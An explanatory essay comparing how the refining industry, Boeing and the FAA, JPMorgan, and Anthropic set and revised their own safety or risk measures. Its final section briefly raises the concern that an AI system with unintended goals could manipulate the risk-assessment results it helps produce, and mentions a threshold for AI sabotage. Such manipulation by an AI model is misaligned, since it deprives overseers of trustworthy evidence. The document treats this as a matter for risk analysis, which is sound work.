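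Critics object that the industry largely chose its own measures. Slides by Keim show that all three unions on the drafting committee, including the Steelworkers, withdrew in August 2009. The Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) notes that the committee also lacked regulators, environmental groups, community leaders and scientific experts. The agency still deemed the standard an "acceptable alternative" to its request, because the standard contained the required kinds of indicators and API had invited wider participation. Oil companies know their equipment better than anyone, but they also benefit from definitions under which few events count.

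The most serious events are also too rare to guide a single plant. Suppose a refinery averages one Tier 1 event a year, and then its true rate doubles to two. If the events are independent, there is still a 41% chance that it will record one or none the following year, and its managers may well conclude that nothing has changed. According to American Petroleum Institute training slides, an indicator needs a minimum amount of data to be statistically valid, whether for a plant, a company or the whole industry. Tier 3 and 4 events are more common and give a plant more data, but each company defines them for itself, so outsiders cannot easily compare companies.

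### Do the indicators predict accidents?

*Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), promises that a program of well-chosen indicators "will serve as your crystal ball." *Process Safety Metrics*, training material from the institute's own safety center, CCPS, is more careful. It teaches companies to test whether each of their Tier 3 and 4 indicators has "leading value," which implies that some may not.

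A good test would follow many plants and check whether those with worse Tier 3 and 4 figures later had more Tier 1 and 2 events. Texas City provides weaker evidence. Escapes of material there rose by 52% in the two years before the explosion, while the injury rate improved. That favors counting leaks, but Texas City is only one refinery, and investigators studied it because it exploded. Other refineries may have had similar increases without a disaster.

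Even an indicator that passed such a test could stop working once bonuses depended on it. When Texas City was paying for completed safety tasks, it reported that 95% of them were complete. But the Chemical Safety Board found that staff there often checked off safety steps they had not carried out, so some of the tasks reported as complete may not have been done.

In his 2009 email, Newman suggested getting around this by asking the managers of Transocean's rigs how many jobs had gone ahead without a discussion of the hazards. He expected them all to answer zero at first. The next question would be how they knew, and he thought they could answer that only by going out on deck to look.

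## The Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions about pilots

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered this kind of malfunction and judged it tolerable because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. That assumption determined how strict the software's safety criterion had to be.

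The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its key evidence comes from Boeing's own documents, and it agrees on the main technical points with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

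### Severity classes

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show the FAA that the design meets the agency's rules. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. This classification determines the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and crew training, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents.

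A catastrophic failure is one that would probably kill several people, and FAA guidance says that no single broken part should be able to cause one. Boeing's limit on the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was 1 in 10 million, a figure that engineers normally state per hour of flight. A major failure, which may make the plane harder to control or give the crew more work, has to be unlikely. The manufacturer does not need to calculate a probability for a minor failure.

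Suppose engineers rate a failure as major because they expect pilots to deal with it easily. They may then decide that one sensor is enough. A reviewer finds that the sensor's failure rate is within the limit for a major failure, and an auditor confirms that the reviewer used the correct limit. The regulator spends its time on systems whose failures are rated more severe. If pilots can't deal with the failure, the plane is dangerous even though all these people did their jobs correctly.

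Something similar happened with MCAS. After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". The MAX had what highway designers call nominal safety, meaning that it complied with the standards.

### A small system becomes a powerful one

The MAX is an update of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines tended to push the nose further up when the nose was already high, so Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. A vane on the side of the plane measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

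The original version of MCAS activated only at high speed and under g-forces that airline passengers rarely experience. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the plane, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The MAX had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight. An earlier version of MCAS on a US Air Force tanker took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing's engineers nevertheless cited the tanker as a reason not to treat MCAS as new.

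According to the NTSB, pilots tried the more powerful system in a simulator and kept it in the same severity class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version after the high-speed one, which Boeing considered the critical case.

Boeing rated a false activation as major in normal flight and as hazardous in more extreme maneuvers. To meet the limit for a hazardous failure, it assumed that the plane would be in those extreme conditions one-thousandth of the time:

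1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

MCAS could therefore fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still pass. The review team objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance it thought was meant for choosing flight tests. In any case, both crashes began during ordinary climbs after takeoff, where Boeing had rated the failure as only major.

Boeing also analyzed what would happen if one vane stopped working while the other gave a false reading. The outcome was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. This seemingly cautious focus on the worst case hid the fact that MCAS had made a much more likely event, a single false reading, far more dangerous.

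### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize unwanted stabilizer movement, counter it without exceptional skill, relieve the pressure on the controls immediately, and follow a memorized procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

The four seconds consisted of one second to notice a malfunction and three to react. They came from guidance for test flights, in which the FAA tells test pilots to wait three seconds after noticing a malfunction before responding. A test pilot knows what is about to go wrong, so the delay makes the test more realistic. Manufacturers seem to have used it to predict how fast airline pilots would respond to a surprise.

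MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could handle. The original limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped the movement after about two seconds, whatever the pilots did. Under the new limit, it could continue for more than nine seconds, so how far the stabilizer moved depended on how quickly the pilots reacted.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the pilot reaction times in the FAA's guidance. The three-second figure dated back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took minutes. The FAA and the industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that methods for predicting how people respond to failures needed improvement. The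 FAA thus had the evidence and the authority to revisit its guidance years before the MAX.

### Boeing's evidence against its own assumption

Boeing also had evidence from simulator tests in 2012. One pilot dealt with a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than 10 seconds and found the failure "catastrophic". A Boeing engineer, assuming some pilots would be too slow, asked two test pilots whether the hazardous rating was appropriate, or "should we step up to catastrophic". Boeing kept the hazardous rating.

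Two pilots are far too few to show what share of airline pilots would respond too slowly. But the rating depended on pilots in general responding in time, so the failure of one professional test pilot to do so was a good reason to test many more.

Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four employees with authority to act for the FAA prepared, reviewed, approved or received them, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the agency. The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved MCAS without knowing about the slow response. He also did not know that the system used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

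Other tests made the failure too easy to recognize. Boeing's testers moved the stabilizer directly instead of giving MCAS a false reading. The pilots saw the stabilizer's control wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier, and saw the nose drop. A false reading from a vane would also have set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not considered how all these warnings together would affect pilots.

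Boeing's engineers raised the right questions. In December 2015, an engineer authorized to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. When an engineer asked about false readings, a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques, so it had answered objections about the equipment with an assumption about pilots.

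Most of those pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flight, and the FAA granted the request. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the change.

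### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, Indonesia, with its left vane reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column began to shake. After the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it again with switches on their controls, but five seconds later MCAS pushed it back down. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. All 189 people on board died.

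The day before, another crew had flown the same plane with the same fault and landed safely after cutting the power to the stabilizer's motor. Their flight is the best evidence for the view that the accident pilots should have coped, but they had help from a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit and worked out what was wrong. Their captain's report did not mention the switches they had used to cut the power.

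In November the FAA instructed MAX pilots to use those switches if a false reading caused the problem. On March 10, 2019, the left vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right vane. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After a second push, the crew apparently used the switches, but the plane was still so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor had power again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

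Boeing assumed that pilots would know the right procedure and use it quickly. The Ethiopian crew seems to have used the right switches, but too late. The NTSB found that the pilots on the three flights responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13.

### Who did the checking

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, so Boeing employees could decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a Boeing design met the rules. The FAA initially let Boeing approve about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later handed over more. It first kept control of safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those as well.

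There is a good case for delegation. Most of the world's aviation authorities use it because it gives them access to engineers with detailed knowledge of complicated designs. Without it, the FAA would also have needed to hire many more specialists, probably including some from Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. That left two technical staff for each of Boeing's airliner programs. Under this system, US airlines had only one passenger death in the decade or so before the 2019 review, although delegation was only one of many possible reasons for that safety record.

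The history of MCAS supports part of this case, since Boeing's own engineers asked about slow pilot reactions and the single sensor. But their questions did not reach people at the FAA who could have acted on them. Boeing's procedures required employees doing delegated work to try to settle problems internally first. They could contact FAA engineers directly about certain technical questions, but had to submit a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on these employees, a risk that AI companies' staff may also face when they assess their own models. The review team did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself if the regulator stayed closely involved. The FAA had not stayed closely involved with MCAS, and the team believed that more involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

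### An assumption that nobody had to test

Having the FAA evaluate MCAS instead of Boeing would not have been enough. FAA engineers would have followed the agency's own guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. They might well have accepted the same rating unless they had seen the 2012 simulator result or noticed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

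The FAA had published the reaction times for use in test flights, and Boeing could cite that guidance when it used them for design. One FAA group was responsible for evaluating manufacturers' assumptions about crews, but the agency's certification and operations staff communicated poorly, and the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully know what MCAS did. At Boeing, the teams that designed systems also assessed their safety. None of these groups was specifically assigned to find out whether ordinary airline pilots, surprised by several alarms at once, would respond in four seconds.

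These two faults need different remedies. A more independent checker could have reported the evidence that Boeing did not share. Somebody also had to run realistic tests with airline pilots. A Boeing employee could have done that as well as an FAA engineer, provided the results were taken into account.

### Repairing the plane and the process

The FAA's review of the MAX (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. Fixing them made this plane safer, but the NTSB warned that the FAA was still using the same process to certify other aircraft. It recommended that manufacturers recheck their assumptions about pilots for all US-certified airliners, taking every possible alert into account, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such assumptions. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review also wanted the FAA to base reaction times on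 scientific studies.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For critical design features of airliners, the law requires the FAA to validate assumptions about human factors, meaning how people perceive and respond to equipment, before it delegates decisions on whether the design complies with the rules. Nobody was previously responsible for validating these assumptions. The change will help only if the FAA has good data on pilots, because an official who checked a manufacturer's four-second response time against the old guidance would repeat the original mistake.

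In July 2026, the FAA decided to give Boeing back another kind of delegated authority, the right to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAXs and 787s (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA had taken over this final approval for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Since September 2025, Boeing and the FAA had inspected planes in alternating weeks and reached similar findings. This was a sensible test of Boeing's inspectors, but they check individual planes before delivery and would not have found the problem with MCAS, which was part of the approved design.

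OPB (2026) reported that the FAA also cleared the MAX 10, the largest version of the plane, in October 2026 after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights. Test flights are better evidence of how a plane behaves than of how airline pilots will respond to a surprise, because test pilots usually know which failure is coming.

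## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss: a changed risk model

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had a group whose job was to check its risk models, whereas nobody at Boeing or the FAA had the specific job of testing the assumption about pilots. In January 2012, one of the bank's offices exceeded its risk limit. The group then approved a new model that roughly halved the office's measured risk, and the portfolio that caused the breach went on to lose about $6 billion.

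Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. A task force of the bank's own managers published its findings in January 2013. In March, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which draws on the bank's internal emails and recorded phone calls.

### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of trading days. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 1% level should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 100. JPMorgan used a 5% level, or one day in 20, for its internal limits.

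To calculate VaR, a bank commonly works out how much its current holdings would have gained or lost under the price changes of each of the past 250 trading days, roughly a year, and ranks the results. Since 5% of 250 is 12.5, the 5% VaR is about the 13th-worst loss. The 1% VaR is about the third-worst.

VaR gives no information about how bad the worst days are. Suppose a portfolio earns $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $1 billion on the other. It will eventually ruin its owner, but the loss comes on only 0.5% of days, so the 1% VaR shows no loss. A VaR limit would not stop a trader from building this portfolio, and might encourage it.

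### A broken limit and a new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion, mostly deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The bank described this portfolio as protection against a bad economy. But its net size tripled in the first three months of 2012, to $157 billion. The trader who built it, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move markets (Better Markets, *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, 2013).

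In mid-January the investment office's VaR rose above its $95 million limit, which pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million for four days in a row. A bank can end such a breach by selling positions to reduce its risk, by raising the limit, or by changing how it calculates VaR. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved raising the bankwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Staff had already told senior managers that they expected a new model to cut the office's VaR by 44%.

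The new model took effect in late January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The office was back within its limit without having reduced its positions, and its traders kept adding to them.

Halving the metric had the same effect as doubling the limit. Yet a temporary $15 million increase in the bank's limit went to the chief executive for approval, while model reviewers well below him could approve the new model. The timing was also suspicious, as it is when an AI company redefines a threshold its models are about to cross.

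The investment office had a respectable argument that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk, and its staff had started work on a replacement in 2011, before the breach. They may well have been sincere, but people up against a limit are the most likely to find it too strict. The bank could have settled the matter by checking how often the portfolio's losses had exceeded each model's VaR. If the old model was too cautious, losses should have exceeded its VaR on well under 5% of days.

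### What the reviewers saw

The mathematician who built the new model had never built a VaR model before. He reported to the trader who had asked for it, and the bank did not give him the extra support he requested.

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, noticed problems with the model. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) describes them using the task force's findings. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next. It also gave some rarely traded contracts the same price on consecutive days, which made them look less volatile than they were. The group approved the model anyway but told the office to automate the spreadsheets and fix the pricing.

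The task force found that the trader, the modeler and the office's own risk staff all wanted the model approved quickly because of the breach. It saw some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the model's flaws. The reviewers also required only limited testing of the model against past results.

After the losses, the group discovered that nobody had automated the spreadsheets. It also found new errors, including one in a formula that measured how much a rate changed from day to day. The modeler had wanted to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet "divided by their sum instead of their average". Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110:

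Intended formula: (110 − 100) / 105 ≈ 9.5%

Spreadsheet: (110 − 100) / 210 ≈ 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change that passed through the formula. Smaller changes produce smaller simulated losses and so a lower VaR. The task force could not determine exactly how much the error had lowered the office's VaR, or when it had entered the spreadsheet.

Kwak argues that the error persisted partly because it lowered VaR, which gave nobody a reason to complain. If the formula had doubled the changes instead, VaR would have gone up, the traders would have had to shrink their bets, and somebody would have inspected the model. He concludes that banks probably underestimate VaR in general. One bank's mistake can't establish that, but the old model's high readings did get plenty of scrutiny, which supports his claim that people inspect a model when VaR is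 high.

### Who else could have objected

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises JPMorgan's main bank, had the authority to question the change. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had told the agency, in routine reports, about the breach and the new model that halved the Chief Investment Office's VaR. The OCC did not follow up at the time.

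Investors knew even less, because when JPMorgan reported in April 2012 that the investment office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter, it didn't mention the new model. On May 10 it went back to the old model, raised the figure to $129 million, and announced large losses. The bank's former chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, later defended the lack of disclosure in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, he argued that the bank had reversed an "interim change" before filing its quarterly report in May, so it legally had no model change to disclose. Whatever its legal merits, this argument would let a bank keep a new model secret while using it, as long as the bank dropped the model before filing its next quarterly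 report.

US and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million in September 2013. By then it had changed its VaR model again. In April 2013, Better Markets counted at least four VaR models for the portfolio since January 2012.

### The rules for checking a model

On April 4, 2011, nine months before the breach, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance for banks on model risk, usually called SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's reference number. It was probably the fullest set of instructions any industry had for reviewing its own measures.

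SR 11-7 told banks to have models validated by people who neither built them nor stood to gain from them. Validators were to examine whether the theory and assumptions behind a model made sense, monitor whether it still worked as markets and products changed, and compare its predictions with what happened. When a bank adjusted a model, the guidance recommended testing the old and new versions against the same outcomes before switching.

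Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed. Under the guidance, critics need incentives to find faults, enough competence to recognize them, and enough influence to make others act. JPMorgan's reviewers were at least partly competent, since they spotted the manual spreadsheets and the stale prices, but they had too little influence. They attached conditions to their approval, and when the office ignored those conditions, nobody stopped it from using the model. It would have been safer to hold the office to the old model's VaR until it had met the conditions.

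On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and withdrew their own versions of the old one. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a group that includes JPMorgan.

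RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the new text still emphasizes effective independent challenge. Enforcement has changed more. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." SR 11-7 was not binding either, but examiners could criticize a bank for falling short of it. A model reviewer who wants to delay a profitable change can no longer cite the threat of that criticism. But JPMorgan approved its faulty model while the stricter text was in effect, so strict guidance alone is not enough to prevent such errors.

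The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, tells banks to prepare for separate guidance on AI.

### Backtesting, worked through

Backtesting means checking a model's past predictions against what happened. It suits banks' VaR models well because every trading day produces a prediction and a result. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out a standard test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). In the US, binding capital rules require this kind of test for banks with large trading businesses, so the requirement does not depend on SR 11-7 or its replacement.

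The test uses VaR at the 1% level and a sample of 250 trading days. A breach is a day on which the loss exceeds VaR. If the model is correct, the expected number of breaches is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5. Chance will produce more in some years and fewer in others. If breaches are independent of each other, the probability of exactly *k* of them is:

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 250 days have breaches. The formula gives 8.1% for no breaches, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These add up to 89.2%, so even a correct model will have five or more breaches in about 11% of years.

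A model whose VaR is too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days, would average five breaches a year. But replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.99 with 0.98 in the formula shows that it would have four or fewer in about 44% of years.

The Basel Committee sorts the results into three zones by the number of breaches. A bank with more breaches has to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, because supervisors multiply the figure from its risk model by a larger number.

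| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier | Correct model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow (now amber) | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.02% | 3.0% |

Supervisors could catch more faulty models by making the green zone smaller, but they would also penalize more correct ones. If green ended at two breaches, the faulty model would pass in only 12% of years, but the correct one would fail in 46%. No cutoff avoids this problem with only 250 days of data. Extra years help if the bank keeps the same model, because the faulty model has only about an 8% chance of three green years in a row.

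The Committee considers a yellow result more likely to come from an inaccurate model than from an accurate one. The faulty model in the table does land in the yellow zone about five times as often as the correct one, but the source of a yellow result also depends on how many banks use each model. If nine banks in ten had the correct model and the tenth had the faulty one, nearly two-thirds of yellow results would come from correct models. Supervisors are therefore sensible to treat yellow as a reason to ask questions. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the rules, encourages a bank in this zone to present more information about its model before the supervisor acts.

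The test is much better at catching large errors. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and losses exceed a model's VaR on 2% of days, the VaR is only about 12% too low. If the VaR is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about 12% of days, or some 30 times a year, which would put the model deep in the red zone. JPMorgan's internal measure was a 5% VaR. If it was half the correct figure, losses would exceed it on about 21% of days under the same assumption, so a few months of past results would probably have exposed the error. The Model Review Group could have run such a test before approving the new model.

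### Where backtesting stops working

When losses are missing from a bank's books, a backtest counts too few breaches and makes a bad risk model look better than it is. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the investment office's traders had hidden losses by valuing their positions at unusually favorable prices. The bank later lowered the portfolio's first-quarter value by $660 million. US prosecutors charged two former employees over the valuations but dropped the case in 2017.

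A backtest counts how often losses exceed VaR, regardless of their size. On April 10, 2012, the portfolio lost about $400 million, roughly six times the average daily VaR that the investment office had reported for the first quarter. A backtest counts that day as one breach, the same as a day when the loss exceeds VaR by a dollar. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee has since moved its capital calculation from VaR to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. It kept VaR for backtesting because an average of rare losses is harder to check than a count of breaches.

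Above all, backtesting needs frequent outcomes. A correct VaR model at the 1% level has two or three breaches a year on average, which is barely enough to test it. At the 0.1% level, a correct model would average one breach every four years, and a model that was wrong by a factor of two would average one every two years, so it could take decades to tell them apart. AI companies have even less data, since they have hardly any comparable record of predicted and actual harm, and no record of the catastrophes they most want to prevent.

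JPMorgan had a measure for rarer losses, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimated the one-year loss that the portfolio should exceed only once in 1,000 years. In early 2012 the estimate rose to about $6.3 billion. The investment office's senior market-risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", partly because they were two to three times as high as before. The portfolio then lost about $6.2 billion.

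If the model was correct, a loss this close to its once-in-1,000-years level should almost never have happened, even though the closeness makes the measure look accurate. Either the bank was extraordinarily unlucky, or even $6.3 billion was too low. Backtesting could not have settled this in advance, because testing a one-in-1,000 claim takes about 3,000 trials without a loss above that level, and each trial here takes a year. The manager could still have found out, without a backtest, that the figure had risen so sharply because the traders were building a much larger portfolio.

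## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

JPMorgan did not tell investors about its new risk model while using it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been much more open about changing one of its safety criteria, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It has published five wordings of the threshold since October 2024 and explained most of the changes. On November 10, 2026, it disclosed that it had met the latest wording. But Anthropic wrote all five itself, and the latest took effect a week before the cutoff date for its next report on whether it had crossed the threshold.

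### Why faster AI research is a warning sign

If AI models do a growing share of the work of building better models, each generation can help produce the next one sooner. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes this concern in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could happen within months.

Companies would then have less time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 18 months to develop after the first warning signs, and safeguards against it take 12 months to build, so they are ready six months early. If AI progress doubles in speed but safety work does not, the ability arrives after nine months and the safeguards are three months late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current rules for managing catastrophic risks, warns that faster AI research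 could make all the other threats it lists develop very quickly, including AI that helps people make biological weapons.

Anthropic also worries that by that point AI systems may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that a system with unintended goals could manipulate the results. The company therefore recommends that analysts consider whether they can trust key evidence.

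The threshold is a proxy. Faster research doesn't hurt anyone by itself, but crossing the threshold should give warning before the dangers arrive. The pace of AI progress is also unusually hard to measure because progress has no natural unit, whereas NASA could measure the rubber missing from an O-ring in thousandths of an inch.

### Five wordings in under two years

| Date | Version | What counts as crossing |
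|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Lower level: AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Upper level: AI progress in one year equals two average years from 2018 to 2024 |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
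| July 2026 | 3.4 | AI could replace all those staff, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and also twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI helped much |

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and adapt without human help, but none for AI research. In Version 2.0, the company downgraded that threshold to a checkpoint for further testing and added one for AI research. It gave two reasons: AI progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks, and AI that can automate AI research may soon be able to automate research in other fields.

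Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) put a number on the upper level. The number was for effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in how developers use it. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training added a factor of 3:

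4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

Two such years would multiply effective compute by 35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Growth of that size in a single year would cross the threshold. But the company described the last factor, 3, as an informal estimate. If it had used 2 instead, the threshold would have been about 550.

The lower level was the first to become hard to assess. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like."

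Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no entry-level researcher threshold, though it has a separate threshold for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research. The July version repeats that sentence but still has no such thresholds.

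### Faster progress or more productive researchers?

Readers then pointed out that the February wording was ambiguous. It could mean that AI progress doubled in speed or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the first meaning.

The choice makes a big difference. Suppose in a normal year computing power triples and better methods add another factor of three, so effective compute grows ninefold. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress means effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. If computing power still triples, better methods have to contribute a factor of 27, or three years' worth of improvements in one year.

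*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) guesses that AI would now need to speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labor alone brings diminishing returns. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery without more computing power takes about 3² = 9 times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

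Her figure depends heavily on this simple model, and she considers the figure very uncertain. She notes that it is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report informally, but people are bad at estimating speedups. Even if the true figure is only fourfold, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold of doubled productivity well before one of doubled progress.

The company said it had always meant progress, and the 2025 wording supports this, because it was about growth in effective compute. But the April version also changed the baseline. The old baseline was the historical record from 2018 to 2024, which outsiders could at least try to check. The new one was the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe and somebody has to estimate. Anthropic presented the update as minor on its website, although it acknowledged "some substantive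 changes" to the threshold in the policy's changelog.

### The July revision

The July change dealt with a gap in the April wording. Suppose a company's models have improved by 10 points a year for several years. The company is now running out of easy ideas, so the pace would fall to 5 points without AI, but with AI's help it stays at 10. Under the April wording, the company meets the requirement for doubled progress because 10 is twice the 5 points it would manage without AI, even though its models are improving no faster than before.

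Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. It therefore added a second comparison, with the fastest pace it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. In the example, this second ratio is only 10/10 = 1. Since July, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

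This is sensible if the only worry is that progress will outrun preparation, but it is a less convincing response to the worry about evidence. In the example, half of the company's progress depends on AI, so its risk assessments may rely on work done by AI even though progress has not sped up.

### A staff survey as evidence

Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, in which Anthropic states how much risk its current models pose and argues for that assessment. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the model.

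METR reviewed the argument in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in the report did not establish this. The survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because it had a small sample and coarse answer options. METR also criticized how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

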